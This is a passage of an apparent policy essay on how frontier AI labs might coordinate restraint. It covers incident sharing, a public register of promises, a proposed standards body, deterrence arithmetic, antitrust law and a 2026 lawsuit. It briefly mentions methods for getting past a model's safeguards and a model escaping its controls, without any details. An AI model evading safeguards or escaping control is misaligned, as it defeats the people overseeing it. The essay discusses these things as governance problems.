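The intermediary's main task would be to decide who needs which details. A working method for getting past a model's safeguards is useful to the engineers who must fix them and to anyone who wants to misuse the model. The other labs may need the method itself, while the public needs only to know that the problem exists. A report can also expose trade secrets, for example if the failure arose from a new training technique. The intermediary could describe the failure and leave out the technique, but this would sometimes make the warning less useful.

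Removing names, as NASA does with aviation reports, encourages reporting, but the reports then can't inform a lab's reputation. A partial remedy is to penalise labs for failing to report an incident instead of for the incident itself. The intermediary would keep a confidential file of who reported what, and would name a lab only if an incident it had not reported came to light. Suppose that reporting does a lab 1 unit of harm, through embarrassment and lost staff time, and that a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming out. Reporting is then the better choice for the lab if the penalty for concealment is above 5 units. If better protection for whistleblowers raised that chance to 50%, a penalty above 2 units would be enough.

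### A public register of promises and breaches

A register would record what each lab had promised and whether it had kept those promises. Watchdogs already do some of this. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, has tracked how companies followed up on the Seoul pledge and logged changes to their published policies. But such groups work mostly from public documents, and labs don't have to respond to them.

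A fuller register would need entries precise enough that readers would interpret them the same way. Each could give the exact promise, what would count as a breach, the evidence, the lab's reply and any earlier breach by a rival that might excuse the lab's own. The register would also need verdicts other than "kept" and "broken". Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to stop training, which is different from breaking it secretly, so "withdrawn with notice" should be a separate category. "Cannot be checked" should be another, and would probably be the most common at first.

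The US securities industry has a comparable register for individuals. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, runs BrokerCheck, a free public database of brokers' work histories, customer complaints and disciplinary records. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used such records and found that advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit more. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year.

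The database therefore contained useful information about future conduct, but some employers hired the offenders anyway. A register of labs would face the same problem, since it could inform customers, investors and governments but not make them act. The finding also supports keeping old breaches visible after the penalty has ended, because they continue to predict behaviour. Unlike a person, however, a lab can change its leadership, so a breach under one chief executive may be a poor predictor of the lab's conduct under the next.

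If a register scored labs by the share of promises they kept, they could raise their scores by making easy promises. A lab that made twenty easy promises and kept them all would score 100%, while one that made ten, including two demanding ones, and broke one of those two would score 90%. The second lab might still have accepted more restraint than the first. Labs would have less reason to collect easy promises if the register listed each promise without calculating a total and recorded what the lab gave up to keep it.

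### The standards body that three labs are planning

On July 14, 2026, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees but overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals and resolves disputes.

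The labs first wanted the government involved. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it went any further.

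In mid-September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been holding talks before Amodei's essay of September 12. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on such a body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

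The body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify independent auditors. It would turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards, as 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) also reports. These standards would give a register something definite to record. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, which the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does to some extent.

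Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs also had not explained how they would enforce the standards. No launch had become public by early December. In the meantime, all three labs had signed the White House accord, which covers some of the same issues but also includes Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The two efforts could merge, or the companies could use each as an excuse to wait for the other.

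Critics object that the labs would be policing themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that companies that "might benefit from weak oversight" cannot write the rules that bind them. It wants mandatory standards under government authority, and says that developers have backslid on their safety commitments over the past year. ARI accepts the usual reply that most of the expertise is inside the labs, but concludes that labs should advise on the rules instead of setting them.

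The comparison with FINRA supports the critics. US brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The labs' plan resembles FINRA in form but lacks the legal authority that makes FINRA's penalties hard to escape. Unless customers or governments insisted on membership, a lab that disliked a ruling could leave.

A standards body could also protect its founders from competition. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face evaluation in the first round, though they might later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the body would become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers with no say in the standards. An expensive audit matters little to a lab with billions in revenue but could stop a start-up from releasing a model. Applying the rules only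 to highly capable models and giving outsiders seats on the board would reduce this risk.

### How the designs compare

The next table compares the proposals, using the single-auditor version of coordinated pausing. The column for the register describes one plausible design.

| | Coordinated pausing | Incident sharing | Public register | Labs' standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | Capability: a model has failed a test | How a model or safeguard failed | Conduct: whether a lab kept a promise | Test results and incidents |
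| To whom | Member labs | Member labs, without names | Everyone | Undecided |
| How fast | As soon as a model fails | Within days | After an inquiry, so weeks or months | Undecided |
| Who verifies it | The auditor | Usually nobody | The register's staff, from documents and tips | Certified outside auditors |
| How long a breach stays on record | Not specified | There is no record by name | Permanently, with a note once the lab has put it right | Undecided |
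| How a lab restores its standing | Not specified; it may restart work after passing the safety threshold | It has no standing to restore | It corrects the breach and complies for a set period | Undecided |
| Penalty for a breach | Damages under the contract | None | Whatever readers of the register choose to do | Undecided |

The proposals that would spread news fastest cover model performance, although restraint depends mainly on how labs behave. The register covers labs' conduct, but that information would reach it late. The standards body could combine the strengths of the other proposals, but the labs have not yet agreed on the features that would make it a deterrent.

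### A lab exceeds the agreed speed

Suppose labs A, B and C agree to limit the computing power they use to train frontier models. In January, A secretly starts a second training run and doubles its speed. With the usual payoffs, while the others comply, A gets 5 units a quarter instead of the 3 it would get by complying, where one unit is a month of ordinary profit. A's discount factor is 0.95 per quarter.

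In the first design, all three labs have contracts with one auditor, whose staff can read their computing logs. In early April the auditor compares A's logs with the limit and finds the extra run. A replies that the run was safety research, which the agreement exempts. The contract requires A to suspend the run while a panel of independent experts examines it. The panel can see the details without passing them to B or C.

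At the end of June the panel finds that most of the run was ordinary training. At the same moment, B and C learn only that A was in breach from January to March. A pays a penalty and stops all frontier training for three months, which cancels the three months of extra progress it had made. It then returns to full membership, but the finding stays on file.

In the second design, the three labs have made public promises that are tracked in a register, but nobody has access to the labs' logs. B and C notice nothing until A releases the model the following January and its abilities suggest that A exceeded the limit. A former employee then reports the second run to the register. A's promise is marked as disputed, and A has three months to answer. A could settle the matter by publishing its training records, but these would reveal its methods, so it issues a general denial.

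In April, fifteen months after the breach began, the register rules against A. B ends its joint testing with A, and an insurer raises A's premiums. Most of A's customers stay because its new model is better. If A complies for a year, the register will mark the breach as corrected, but no one can make A give up its lead.

The penalty needed to deter A depends on how long it gains from the breach and how long it waits to be punished.

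| Design | Quarters in which A gains | Quarters until the penalty | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor, with the disputed run suspended | 1 | 2 | 2.2 months of profit |
| Auditor, with the run continuing during the dispute | 2 | 2 | 4.3 months |
| Register | 5 | 5 | 11.7 months |

Suspending the disputed run halves the necessary penalty, even though the panel takes just as long to decide. Labs would resist this rule because they could lose three months' work on a model over a mistaken accusation. If the register caught only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to double to almost two years of profit. A register has no power to impose even a small penalty. These figures also leave out the value of A's lasting lead, which is much greater in the second design.

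A could still evade the auditor by ending the contract before starting the second run, which would at least alert its rivals, or by training in a data centre that nobody else knew about. Labs could combine the designs by having the auditor send its findings to the register. Customers, insurers and governments could then act on evidence that they could not have collected themselves.

### What competition law allows

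Both designs assume that competing companies may lawfully agree to limit their speed. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Successful private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and executives can go to prison for the clearest violations.

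Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. It exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave enough competition in place.

The legal risk depends heavily on what labs share.

| What labs share or agree | Legal risk | Reason |
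|---|---|---|
| A new attack that works on several models | Low | It helps each lab protect its customers and has little bearing on prices or output |
| Test methods and safety standards | Usually low | Customers gain, but a standard can also shut out rivals |
| Computing plans, release dates or the abilities of unreleased models | Higher | Rivals can predict one another's next moves and compete less |
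| A joint slowdown | Highest | It directly limits what the labs produce |

Competition authorities distrust exchanges of the kind of information that makes restraint enforceable. Until 2023, US guidelines for the healthcare industry set conditions under which the authorities would normally not challenge exchanges of price and cost data. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each figure, none could account for more than a quarter of it, and it had to be impossible to identify any individual company's data. These conditions stop companies from monitoring one another, so information that met them would not help labs detect cheating. There are also so few frontier labs that it might be impossible to hide which data came from which lab.

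An agreed slowdown is the hardest case under antitrust law. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but says a court could easily regard it as a restriction of output, a classic violation of the Sherman Act. A good motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem.

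An agreement that covers only technology can still break EU competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers withheld a benefit from the public, whereas AI labs that agreed to slow development would be holding back something they considered dangerous. That difference should help the labs under Article 101's exemption, but they would have to show that consumers gained from the slowdown and that a less restrictive agreement would not have achieved the same gain.

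Alaga and Schuett suggest that labs could reduce the antitrust risk by making separate promises to pause, without discussing them, or by each signing a contract with the same auditor. They say they are not antitrust experts. Neither solution is certain to work. US courts sometimes find that competitors who all dealt with one intermediary had agreed with each other, if each joined because it knew the others would. Separate promises are legally safer, but if they are unconditional, they give rivals no reason to pause too.

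A promise to stop if rivals do is legally riskier, even when a company makes it in public. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a call with stock analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled. A chief executive who publicly offered rivals a conditional slowdown would have a much better motive, but the offer would take a similar form.

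Felstead finds a related problem in OpenAI's charter. The company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but assisting a rival presumably needs the rival's consent, and the two commitments together could amount to an agreement to restrict output.

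### Clean teams and exemptions

Companies planning a merger often use a "clean team", a small group that may see both sides' secrets but takes no part in commercial decisions. It passes on only conclusions that would not help either company compete. Labs could have outside experts do the same, examining each lab's computing logs and telling the others only whether it had kept within the agreed limit. This would address much of the concern about exchanging information, as well as the labs' fear for their trade secrets. It would not make a joint slowdown lawful, because the labs would still have agreed to slow down.

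Only governments can remove that risk. Felstead discusses four options for the United States:

| Option | What it would do | Would it cover a joint slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantee the rule of reason for qualifying projects and limit plaintiffs to their actual losses | Only if Congress removed the present exclusion of output limits |
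| Copy the exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Protect exchanges of information about AI threats | No |
| Issue new guidelines for cooperation between competitors | Show which safety projects the authorities would leave alone | Possibly, but guidelines do not bind courts |
| Ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan | Tell labs how it views that plan | Possibly, but private plaintiffs could still sue |

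For the first option, Felstead suggests a narrow exception for limits that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. These conditions suit coordinated pausing, in which a failed test triggers each pause, better than a general agreement to keep development slow. They would also help keep labs from using safety as an excuse to save money or protect their profits.

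In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but Altman saw no need to wait for one. Both may be right, because a lab can admit evaluators or share information about a dangerous attack without an exemption, but would take a serious risk by agreeing with rivals to slow down. The political prospects for an exemption are poor. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies.

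### The lawsuit over the September statements

Within a week of the essay, on September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that this would make subscriptions worth less than under normal competition.

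The plaintiffs' main evidence is what the four chief executives said publicly on September 12. They also cite the July statement, in which senior employees wrote of the pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies replace individual responsibility with collective restraint. They do not object if a company slows down by itself, or if companies ask the government for rules or an exemption.

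The plaintiffs must show an agreement. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, a case based on similar behaviour by competitors cannot go to trial without facts that suggest they agreed. Three executives endorsed a fourth's essay within nine hours, which is more than coincidence, but they were replying to a public proposal and named no speed or date. The talks about a standards body could matter more if they covered the pace of development. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult because all four companies kept releasing better models.

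No ruling was public by early December 2026. If the court dismissed the case because the executives had never made an agreement, labs that wanted to make one would still not know whether it was legal. If the case went ahead, the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand internal messages about cooperation, and the labs' own lawyers might discourage discussion of it in the meantime. Anthropic announced its November training delay as its own decision, so the delay fits within what the plaintiffs say they accept.

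### Labs outside the scheme

Even a lawful agreement would not bind labs that had not joined. Alaga and Schuett argued in 2023 that a pause by American labs would not let Chinese companies meaningfully catch up. They reasoned that pauses would be short, that US export controls limited China's access to advanced chips, and that Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier language models because they feared their government's reaction. The last reason is weaker now that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have released strong models that anyone can download. The argument about chips still has some force, but the one about short pauses does not apply to a long slowdown.

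Suppose the members of an agreement are nine months ahead of the best outsider and want to keep a lead of at least three months. If they stop completely while the outsider continues at its usual speed, they can wait six months. If they go at half speed, the agreement can last a year. In both cases they delay the frontier by six months. A longer delay would require the outsiders to slow down too, or the members to accept a smaller lead.

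An agreement could release its members if an outsider came within three months of them. Members would then risk less by joining, and would have less reason to cheat out of fear of being overtaken. But they would need to measure the outsider's progress, and a member that wanted to resume racing might exaggerate it.

Open-weight models cause a separate problem for coordinated pausing. A lab can restrict access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. Alaga and Schuett therefore say that participating labs should not release the weights of frontier models. That would exclude developers whose business depends on open releases, unless the scheme let them keep publishing models well behind the frontier.

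Chinese and open-weight developers could join an incident-sharing system more easily than an agreement that required them to slow down or give rivals access to their training runs. They too would benefit from learning how another developer's model had escaped its controls. Both American and Chinese companies would have to trust the intermediary, and they might not all trust a body founded by three American labs.
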